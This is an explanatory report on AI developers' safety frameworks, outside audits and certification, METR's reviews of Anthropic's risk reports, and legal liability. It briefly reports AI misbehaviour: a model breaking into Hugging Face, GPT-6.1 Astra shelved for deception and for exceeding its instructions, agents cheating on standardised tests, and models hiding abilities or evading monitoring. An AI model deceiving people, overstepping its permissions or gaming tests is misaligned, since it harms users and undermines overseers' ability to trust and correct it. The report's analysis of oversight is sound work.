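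*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a monitoring system that OpenAI had meanwhile introduced. The system checks every token (a word or part of a word) that the model processes, and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing required. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises whether the safeguards are good enough, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. OpenAI released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra.

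The rules worked less well for the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was not running the new monitoring on it because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A developer has to estimate a model's abilities before testing them, and it decides how closely to monitor the tests based on that estimate.

### Thresholds, security and decision-makers compared

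The frameworks cover different dangers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one for the automation of AI research. It has none for cyberattacks, the danger that delayed Astra. OpenAI has thresholds for cyberattacks but none for sabotage by a model acting on its own goals.

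Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic's requires less acceleration. Its threshold is crossed if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution plausibly doubles the rate of progress. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years of growth into one, an 81-fold gain. One version of OpenAI's Critical threshold requires developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Anthropic revised its definition in April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

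For the security of model weights, Anthropic and Google refer to a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Level 2 should stop opportunistic professional hackers, and level 4 should stop most operations by the leading state hacking agencies. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 for any developer whose models can help experts create new biological weapons or can automate AI research. For itself, it promises only to maintain its current protections, known as ASL-3, and to research stronger ones. The April 2026 version of Google's framework added a level 2+, which *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, counts among that version's main improvements.

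| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2026 | April 2025; rewrite under way | April 2026 |
| Thresholds | Four capability thresholds | High and Critical levels in three categories | Critical capability levels, with "tracked" levels in some areas |
| Security of weights | ASL-3 now; RAND level 4 recommended to the industry | Lists of security controls | Numbered security levels, including 2+ |
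| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Internal governance bodies |
| Outside review | Required in limited cases | When OpenAI thinks it is warranted and feasible | "Where required or appropriate" |

Anthropic's rule on outside review is the most detailed, but it rarely applies. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must get a full external review only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. In other cases, a review can be requested by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. OpenAI went beyond its own written policy in November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside research groups would examine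 its models and safeguards on site. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page uses the phrase "where required or appropriate", and the independent analysis of version 3.1 finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's change log describes the October 2024 version as maintaining a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". A footnote in that version made an exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones.

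Anthropic made smaller amendments before the 2026 rewrite. In 2024 it found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. It reasoned that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little risk. This reasoning may be right, but Anthropic first applied the standard to a model eight days later, and outsiders could not tell whether it had corrected a mistake or removed a requirement it was about to miss.

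Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, ended the general promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a model past the automated-research threshold:

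- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

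Suppose Anthropic and one careless rival are both close to automating AI research. Anthropic has no clear lead and the rival has no strong safety case, so neither promise applies. This is also when a race is most likely to tempt both companies to cut corners.

Anthropic says it made the change because a pause by one company may not make the world safer. If others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" and says it is preparing for it. In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and grades itself against those goals. If it justifies going ahead mainly by the risks other developers already create, its board and the Trust must both approve the report.

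Critics answer that the old promise was valuable because it did not depend on rivals. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast", and had urged him to hold the company to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust such commitments from any AI company. The critics are more convincing about trust, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and could have foreseen the problem when it made the promise. Anthropic's argument about consequences is harder to dismiss, because nobody knows whether rivals would slow down if it did.

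In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A company can pause, then, without having promised to. But a pause on general release does not in itself stop training or internal use, and Anthropic can end it at any time unless one of the two situations in the policy applies.

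### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI made its promise conditional a year earlier. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

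OpenAI's reason is similar to Anthropic's. Once a dangerous system is widely available, strict safeguards on a second one prevent less harm, since criminals can use the first. The weakness is that the least careful company sets the minimum. If OpenAI requires a protection level of 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a comparable model at 3, OpenAI could drop its own requirement to just above 3, as long as it judged that the overall risk would not rise much. Under Anthropic's second promise, by contrast, careful competitors oblige it to raise its precautions.

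Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" but would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one. The contrast with the earlier limit exaggerates the change, because the old framework rated a model's risk after safeguards, whereas the new one rates its capabilities before them. A model rated High in 2025 could therefore have counted as medium under the earlier rules if its safeguards were good. OpenAI's willingness to consider such a release if a rival goes first is a more substantial concession.

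Other critics focused on what the safeguards must achieve. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, found the new structure more sensible but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger, arguing that it did not meet the definition of severe harm and that terms of service could deal with it. Mowshowitz disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepting that persuasion partly needs a response from society but not that this excused OpenAI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to address legal requirements in California and the EU, includes a heading for "harmful manipulation".

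In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the text no longer fitted the systems it was building. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI said the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Whether it did matters because a framework needs staff with the time and authority to run its tests.

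### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed this the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Staff had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), but the new model did poorly on alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more prone than earlier models to deception and to exceeding its instructions in pursuit of a task.

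OpenAI's response to its own tests is good evidence that internal standards can affect a commercial decision. The company had a nearly finished product and a launch month, ran tests that could produce an unwelcome result, and acted on that result. No law is known to have required it to do so.

Outsiders can infer less about how strict the standard is. OpenAI has not said publicly what score the model needed or how far below it fell, so outsiders cannot check whether the company set the required score before seeing the results or whether earlier models would have passed. The public is also more likely to hear about a model that clearly failed than about one that barely passed. The published framework may not have been the basis for the decision, because its thresholds concern what a model can do, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it tended to behave.

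OpenAI's motives are uncertain too. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack. It had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so cancelling an upgrade was a smaller loss than cancelling its only advanced model would have been. It then released another model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode is therefore not evidence of whether OpenAI would hold back a model for a year while a competitor took its customers.

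Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. OpenAI has since written down more of its practice. On the day of the report, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The paper described full safety cases, evidence-based arguments of the kind used in aviation, as an aspiration. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests among the requirements for using a model internally. If OpenAI published the pass mark for those tests in advance, outsiders could judge its next cancellation or release much better.

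### Making a promise costly to drop

A company can arrange matters so that changing its own rules attracts attention and takes time.

A public change log takes the least effort of these arrangements. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online with marked-up copies showing most of the changes, so outsiders can see that it narrowed its security standard days before applying it. It does the same for its safety goals, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and target date of a red-teaming goal that the company completed in October 2026. Google DeepMind also lists its versions, but instead of issuing a press release for version 3.1, it added a note to its September 2025 announcement, so a reader who relied on new announcements would have missed the change.

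None of the three companies is known to have a notice period. Anthropic promises to publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date", so it can announce a weaker rule and rely on it the same day. In May 2025, a 60-day wait would have forced Anthropic either to meet its original security standard or to delay the model. The wait should apply only to changes that weaken a rule, since nobody benefits from delaying a stronger one. A company that needed to correct a bad rule quickly could still do so if it declared an exception and explained it.

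Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy in consultation with the Trust. At OpenAI, the chief executive can approve changes on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, although the board can reverse the decision. Requiring board approval makes directors take responsibility for weakening a policy, but it offers limited protection if they share the executives' view of the competition. Anthropic's 2024 policy already required board approval, and the 2026 rewrite still went ahead. A stronger rule would let the Trust veto changes that weaken the policy, instead of only being consulted.

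Employees can notice breaches that published documents don't reveal. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches anonymously and have more than one person to report to, including an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Until July 2026, it shared completely unredacted risk reports with all regular-clearance staff. It now guarantees them to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of the information and the company's growth, so fewer people can compare the full report with what they see at work. Because the company writes its own policy, its board can also approve a weaker rule, and employees then have no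 breach to report when the company follows it.

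## Certification and outside audit

Outsiders check AI companies in two main ways. Certifiers compare a company's procedures with a published standard and issue a certificate if the procedures meet it. They follow detailed rules on competence and impartiality, but they look mostly at how the company is managed. Research groups such as METR assess the risks of a developer's models by examining the models or the developer's argument that they are safe, and then write a report. They negotiate the terms of this work with each developer.

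### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO and IEC leave the checking to private certifiers, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Britain has the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the Netherlands has the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA), and the United States has the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). These bodies assess certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for organisations that certify management systems. According to UKAS, accreditation confirms that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. Accreditation staff also attend real audits to observe the certifiers, as UKAS did in Britain, the United States, China and India during its pilot for ISO/IEC 42001.

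An auditor who can check a factory's quality system may not know what to ask about training data. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore adds requirements for organizations that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI and how they calculate the length of an audit. BSI published the British edition, *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), on 8 July 2025. AWS and Anthropic had announced their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates months earlier, so their first audits took place before these rules were published.

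In the first stage of an audit, auditors review documents, including the company's AI policy, its risk assessments and a list of which of the standard's 38 controls it applies, with reasons for leaving any out. In the second, they interview staff and inspect records to find out whether people follow the documents. They check only a sample, because checking every record would take too long. They might pick five AI systems and check each one's files for an assessment of its effects on people, test results from before release, the name of whoever approved it and a log of later incidents. If the company's policy requires red-teaming, they look for evidence that it took place and that someone acted on the results, but they do not normally attack the model themselves.

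Auditors who check only a sample of a company's AI systems can miss many problems. Suppose that 3 of a company's 30 systems never had an impact assessment, and the auditors pick 5 systems at random. The chance that they pick none of the three is (27 × 26 × 25 × 24 × 23) / (30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26), or about 57%. Auditors can improve their chances by choosing the riskiest systems, but they depend partly on the company to identify them.

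The company must correct any serious failure before it gets the certificate, but a plan to correct a minor one is enough. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance visit and carry out a fuller audit before the certificate expires. If the company stops meeting the standard, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

### Accredited certifiers and the number of certificates

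BSI, the British Standards Institution, was the first certifier that UKAS accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI (2025) announced the accreditation on 17 November 2025, along with one from the Dutch RvA, although CEPA dates the UKAS accreditation to January 2026 and a trade association notice, BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026), is dated 27 January. An American accreditation from ANAB followed in March, according to BSI (2026). BSI is also Britain's national standards body, so it helps write the standard, sells copies of it and charges companies for audits against it.

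Competitors soon gained accreditation too. ISOQAR had its UKAS accreditation by early March, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA has also announced its own. Both were among seven certifiers in the first group of UKAS's pilot, and another 12 were applying.

A company can also buy a certificate from a firm that no accreditation body has examined. In an announcement republished as *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, BSI warned of a "wild west" of unchecked or unaccredited providers as firms rushed to advertise AI audits. BSI benefits if buyers insist on accredited certifiers, but the warning is still useful to buyers because accredited and unaccredited certificates can look much alike. A buyer can look for the accreditation body's mark and confirm with that body that the certifier's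 accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001.

There seems to be no reliable public count of certificates. BCG said in January 2026 that it was among the first 100 holders, and the total has probably grown since then because more certifiers have been accredited. Anyone counting certificates would have to decide whether to include unaccredited ones, and whether four separately certified subsidiaries of one group count once or four times.

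### A narrow certificate and a broad claim

Every certificate has a scope, a sentence or two naming the activities, and often the sites, that the auditors examined. The company proposes the scope. For example, a hypothetical company, Halden, sells ten AI products and employs 1,000 people to build and run them. It asks a certifier to audit only "the development and support of the invoice-reading service", which employs 60 people. Audit time depends heavily on how many people are in scope, so this costs far less than auditing the whole company. Halden passes and writes "Halden is certified to ISO/IEC 42001" on its home page, without saying that the certificate covers only one of its ten products.

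A hospital considers buying Halden's chatbot to advise patients. Its purchasing department sees Halden's claim to be certified and accepts it, although no auditor has examined the chatbot, the team that built it or how that team handles complaints. The certificate covers only one of Halden's ten products, so if each product has the same number of customers, nine in ten customers would be wrong to think it covers what they bought.

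ISO/IEC 17021-1 is meant to prevent this. It requires certifiers to make their clients agree not to imply that a certificate covers activities outside its scope or that it certifies a product. But enforcing the rule means confronting a paying client, and vaguer wording such as "our certified approach to responsible AI" is hard to police. The hospital would do better to ask for the certificate, read its scope and ask Halden to confirm in writing whether the chatbot falls within it.

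Large companies also hold narrow certificates; CEPA notes that AWS, Google and Microsoft have certified parts of their AI operations. This isn't necessarily misleading, since starting with one division is a sensible way to learn how to run the system. But two companies with the same certificate may have had very different shares of their work audited.

Even a certificate with a wide scope does not guarantee that a particular safeguard is switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic had left the bioweapon filters off for 11 months in chats with its contractors. Anthropic had announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and it disclosed the gap itself in its August 2026 risk report. The gap is weak evidence about the quality of the audit, because the contractors' system may have been outside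 the certificate's scope or the auditors' sample. But a customer who assumed from the certificate that all of Anthropic's biological safeguards were running would have been wrong.

### SOC 2, STAR for AI and AIUC-1

Business buyers often ask for a SOC 2 report as well. In a SOC 2 examination, which is defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), licensed accountants examine a service provider's controls for security and, if the provider chooses, for availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. For a Type 1 report, they judge whether the controls are well designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, they test whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. The report lists the tests and any failures, so it contains more detail than a certificate, but buyers normally have to sign a confidentiality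 agreement to read it. SOC 2 was not written for AI, so a provider could control access to its servers very well and still run a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, launched STAR for AI in October 2025 to extend its older registry of cloud providers. At the first level, a company answers a questionnaire about its AI controls and publishes the answers in the registry, with no outside audit required. At launch, the second level also required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The scheme's main advantage is that it puts a company's answers, including any false ones, on the public record.

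AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents from the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, comes closest to testing what a product does. In November 2026 Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, described a new joint offering from the AICPA and the start-up that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Accountants check the controls and testers probe the agent, with new tests every quarter (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

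Frequent testing matters because AI products change quickly. A developer that updates the model behind an agent every six weeks will make eight or nine updates between annual surveillance visits, but only about two between quarterly tests. However, a developer that knows roughly what the quarterly testers will try can train the agent to pass. This is a practical concern because CAISI found that agents try to cheat on standardised tests.

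| Scheme | Does it examine management, controls or model behaviour? | Who checks | How often | What a buyer can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management, with a sample of controls | A certifier, accredited or not | Every year, with renewal after three | A certificate and its scope |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Controls, mostly for security | Licensed accountants | Usually every year | A detailed report, in confidence |
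| STAR for AI | Controls as the company describes them; management too at the second level | The company; a certifier at the second level | Usually every year | Answers in a public registry |
| AIUC-1 | Controls and the behaviour of AI agents | Auditors and technical testers | Tests every quarter | A certificate |

All four schemes partly replace a customer's right to inspect the supplier, which is a stronger check. The Oversight Institute's *Right to Audit*, a glossary entry on contract terms, notes that suppliers often resist such inspections and instead offer SOC reports or ISO certificates, which are narrower and often describe a single point in time. This substitution is reasonable when a supplier has thousands of customers, because it could not let each one send auditors. It works less well for a customer with an unusual risk that the standard audit does not cover.

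### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

None of these schemes was designed to assess whether a frontier model could cause a catastrophe. Developers write their own assessments of that risk and have begun to let outsiders review them. The best-documented example of such a review is METR's work with Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight claims to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models are hiding strong abilities, and expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about. It thinks that testing would probably have revealed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that monitoring and sandboxes would probably limit the damage from misalignment that appears only in certain situations. The remaining claims cover other issues,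 including deliberate sabotage of a model's training. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", a less reassuring rating than it gave in February.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, gives METR's assessment of this argument. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but did neither. The reviewers changed some wording after Anthropic's feedback but none of their conclusions.

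Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This makes their conclusion much less reassuring, since the next big improvement in the models could make it wrong. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

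A certifier's yes or no could not have conveyed any of this. The review is most useful for separating a conclusion from the reasons behind it. METR (2026) had done the same in its spring review of the February risk report, agreeing that the risk from AI automating research was very low but finding Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

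Both times, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the reasoning behind it. Anthropic may have been right, or a reviewer who needs the company's cooperation may find it easier to criticise its reasoning than its conclusions. Two reviews are too few to tell which explanation is correct.

Access has varied from one review to the next. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, answered questions in writing and let METR interview staff. In March, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it supplied the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. The October reviewers had less access than either of these teams. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta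 and OpenAI, none of which is required to take part again.

### Closer access and heavier redaction

Five days before the October review came out, Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement, which gave six METR employees company laptops, desks in its offices and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Сизов (2026) reported the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

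METR published the first results from deeper access on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report helps explain why. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2, called it more likely too high than too low, and added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

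The gap between 1.97 and 2 matters because, under Anthropic's policy, a plausible doubling of the rate of progress is a threshold that can trigger a full external review. In most such measurements the gap would be trivial. The public wording was defensible, but it left readers thinking that Anthropic was further from the threshold than it may have been, and only someone who could read both versions would have noticed.

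The public still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment it could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

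The prospect of an outside review can also improve a company's own checks. After the summer's hacking incidents, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three of the four break-ins by its models that it eventually reported. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's staff came across them in August while assembling files for METR, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company might not have found the case so soon if it had not had to hand over its records. It then scanned some 481 million transcripts, examined the 9.2 million flagged ones more closely, and found no other cases as serious.

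### Is METR independent?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants generally cannot audit a company if they have lived with or dated people who work there, and Gyges thinks METR would fail such a test. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

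The social ties are a problem, but they are hard to avoid while few people can evaluate frontier models and many of those people have worked together. METR has also published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. Money seems to be less of a concern than it is for most auditors, since METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September under an unpaid agreement. A different weakness of that evaluation was that Anthropic could edit METR's draft of the summary before METR approved the final text.

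Gyges's most persuasive argument is about METR's authority. Anthropic compared its new arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank cannot remove its examiner, whereas Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and can presumably end the arrangement when it likes. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Even if METR takes no money, it depends on Anthropic for access because it has no other way to see the models and internal records.

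### The accord's undefined auditor

The accord of September 2026 calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator, and the six signatories have promised to hire one by 31 December. Desai complains that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep the promise either by asking a firm that helped design its controls to examine three of them and report that they work, or by giving specialists access to its models and records for months.

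Each missing definition gives a developer a way to make the audit easier. An accounting firm may know how to test controls but not how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, while the reverse may be true of a technical group. Desai accepts that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything, which suggests that a thorough audit needs both. Scope is also a problem, as it was for Halden. A company can announce that it has passed an external audit even if the auditors examined cybersecurity controls and left out biological risks.

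Auditors also face a subtler pressure, because the developer pays them and they want to be hired again next year. Suppose a careful firm needs 60 days for an audit and a careless one needs 10. If both charge the same daily rate, the careful audit costs six times as much, and the accord gives a developer no reason to pay the difference. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, therefore argues for rules that would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

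A-LIGN and Schellman both sell audits, and Schellman was one of the seven certifiers in the first group of UKAS's pilot. Rules on qualifications and accreditation would bring them business and might exclude non-profits such as METR, which have more experience with frontier models but no accreditation for this kind of work. Care is therefore needed over who writes the rules, but these concerns are a poor reason to have none, because the remedies Desai proposes would bind her own firm too. They include disclosing commercial ties before the work starts and stating what an audit left out. She also warns that audits must not become too expensive for smaller developers.

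The accord does not require developers to publish their audits either. Even a short published version would let outsiders tell a serious audit from a token one if it gave the auditor's name and fee and the audit's scope and overall conclusion.

### What financial auditors have to do

Congress addressed many of these problems in financial auditing through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which it passed after the energy company Enron collapsed amid accounting fraud in 2001. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000. The Act requires independent directors, not managers, to hire and oversee a listed company's auditor. The auditor cannot also keep the company's books or design its financial systems, and the partner in charge must step aside after five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board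 (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers | METR at Anthropic | Auditors of US listed companies | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Accreditation, though it is optional | Anthropic's own criteria | Registration with the PCAOB | Undefined |
| Who pays | The audited company | Nobody, for the September 2026 evaluation | The audited company, through independent directors | The developer hires; no other rule |
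| Scope | Proposed by the company and stated on the certificate | Agreed for each review | The accounts of the whole company | The developer's controls, without details |
| Conflicts of interest | Accredited certifiers may not advise clients on their management systems | No shares in the developer or financial dependence on it | Bans on bookkeeping and several other services | Undefined |
| Publication | The certificate, but not the audit report | METR's findings, with redactions | The auditor's opinion, every year | No requirement |

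Companies still pay their auditors, so independence rules reduce the pressure on auditors without removing it. The rules also need updating. In August 2026 the AICPA was reconsidering its independence rules because of new technology and private-equity investment in accounting firms, according to *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* (Cohn, 2026).

The accord's signatories could copy some of this quickly. The independent board committees they have promised could choose the auditor, set its fee and receive its report before managers do. A one-sentence rule could bar a firm from auditing controls it designed.

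Writers of AI audit standards cannot copy the accounting rules. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with detailed accounting principles, and another auditor with the same records should usually reach much the same opinion. AI has no agreed method for deciding that a model's risk is "low". In October, METR and Anthropic researchers looked at the same evidence about the speed of AI research, and METR reported that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Strict independence rules would make an auditor more willing to report bad news, but the auditor would still need a reliable way to find it.

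## How law gives voluntary standards force

Judges and legislators can attach legal consequences to documents that nobody had to adopt. A court may use a standard to decide whether a company was careless, or penalise a company that falsely claimed to follow one. A legislature may give companies that follow a standard a defence against lawsuits, or require companies to follow policies they wrote themselves.

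### Negligence and reasonable care

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Few statutes spell out what reasonable care means, so both sides cite published standards as evidence. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, cites two examples. In a case against the cruise line Royal Caribbean, a federal court in Florida held that "advisory guidelines and recommendations, while not conclusive, are admissible". In a South Carolina case about a child who fell from a school's monkey bars, the appeals court decided that the jury should have heard about national playground safety guidelines, although the guidelines were not binding on the school.

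A court can also require more than an industry's usual practice. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. In a later case, he reasoned that a company is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by its size, L. Suppose properly sealing off a test environment costs $200,000 and removes a 5% chance of a break-in that would do $10 million of damage. P × L is $500,000, so a court could find a company that skipped this step careless even if no AI standard mentioned test environments.

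Fryc writes that courts already use frameworks like the AI RMF to define the standard of care. The cases he cites for this concern playgrounds, ships and other products, and none applies the AI RMF. His claim is still a reasonable prediction about AI cases, because the underlying rule is old and general. But because the AI RMF sets no level of acceptable risk, following it does not prove that a product was safe enough. The framework's more concrete advice may matter more in court. For example, a company with no way to switch off a malfunctioning agent would struggle to explain why it ignored guidance NIST published in 2023.

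Some plaintiffs avoid having to prove that a chatbot's maker was careless by arguing that the chatbot is a defective product, for which the maker is strictly liable. According to Fryc, most states let juries consider industry standards in such cases too, but a minority do not. Pennsylvania courts, for example, refused to let a scaffold maker defend its design by showing that it met industry standards.

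Following a standard may also protect a company from punitive damages, which courts award for especially bad conduct. Fryc lists exceptions, including the case of a carmaker that met industry standards but knew of a remaining danger and neither fixed it nor warned buyers. This exception matters for AI developers because a thorough risk assessment creates a record of what the company knew. A developer that documents a serious risk and releases the model unchanged may be worse off in court than one that never assessed the risk. Courts can reduce this perverse incentive by treating the failure to assess risks as careless in itself.

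### When a broken pledge is deception

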